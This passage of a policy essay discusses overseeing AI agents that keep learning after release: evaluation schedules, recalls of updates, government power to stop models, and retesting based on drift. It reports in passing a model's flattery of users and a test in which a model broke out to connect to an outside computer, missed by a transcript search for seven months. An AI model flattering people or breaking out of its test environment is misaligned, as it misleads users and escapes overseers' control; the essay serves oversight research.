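Models are already improving faster through ordinary releases. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Learning on the job would add further gains between releases. METR published its conclusions about automated research on November 5, 16 weeks after the date of the models it reviewed. On the learning curve used earlier, an agent with a τ of 60 working days would make 74 percent of its eventual gain in 16 weeks, and one with a τ of 250 would make 28 percent.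 A fast learner would make nearly all its gains before even a monthly check. These are gains in usefulness, and the abilities that matter for safety may grow more slowly or not at all.

How quickly people notice a problem depends on how visible it is. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within three days. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its four break-ins, which happened in January 2026. An automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed it because the search left out some of the tests that had internet access. Anthropic found those tests in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. This shows that a developer can search a very large record once it knows what to look for. A gradual change in an agent's judgment would probably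 be harder to search for than a connection to an outside computer.

Withdrawing an update is fastest when every copy uses the same weights. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. If each agent has its own weights, the developer can restore an earlier saved version, but the customer loses everything its agent has learned since. A company whose agent had spent six months learning its accounts would resist that, and the developer might hesitate for fear of losing the customer. If an agent learns by writing notes, deleting a bad one is easier, though other notes may already repeat what it said. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

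Governments may not be able to force a withdrawal either. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "Power to stop" among the gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

### Inspections instead of a single check

In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that many proposals for regulating AI assume a developer finishes training a model, checks it and then releases it. He expects this sequence to disappear soon, because if millions of work sessions change the model every day, no single moment separates training from use. He therefore suggests that any government that wants safety evaluations inspect developers every month or quarter. He also sees this change as a reason not to lock in safety rules now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year.

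Regular inspections would catch changes like CodeBot's, which a check before release cannot. The strongest objection to replacing that check with inspections is that the danger changes most at release if an update makes agents much more capable on the first day, either because the new model is better or because it starts with lessons from stored sessions. A developer that released such an update the day after a quarterly inspection could have it running in millions of copies for three months before an outside inspector looked at it. Inspections alone are therefore safest if agents learn slowly, as they would if Patel is right that the first version will be weak, and least adequate for the sudden jump he also predicts.

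A developer could keep the release check and schedule later checks based on how much the agents have changed, as well as by date. The Oxford researchers suggest measuring how far a model has moved from the version that evaluators tested and retesting it automatically once it passes a set distance. A fast learner would then be retested within days, while a slow one might go months without a test. Nobody has yet shown how to measure that distance so that a small number reliably means a small change in behaviour.
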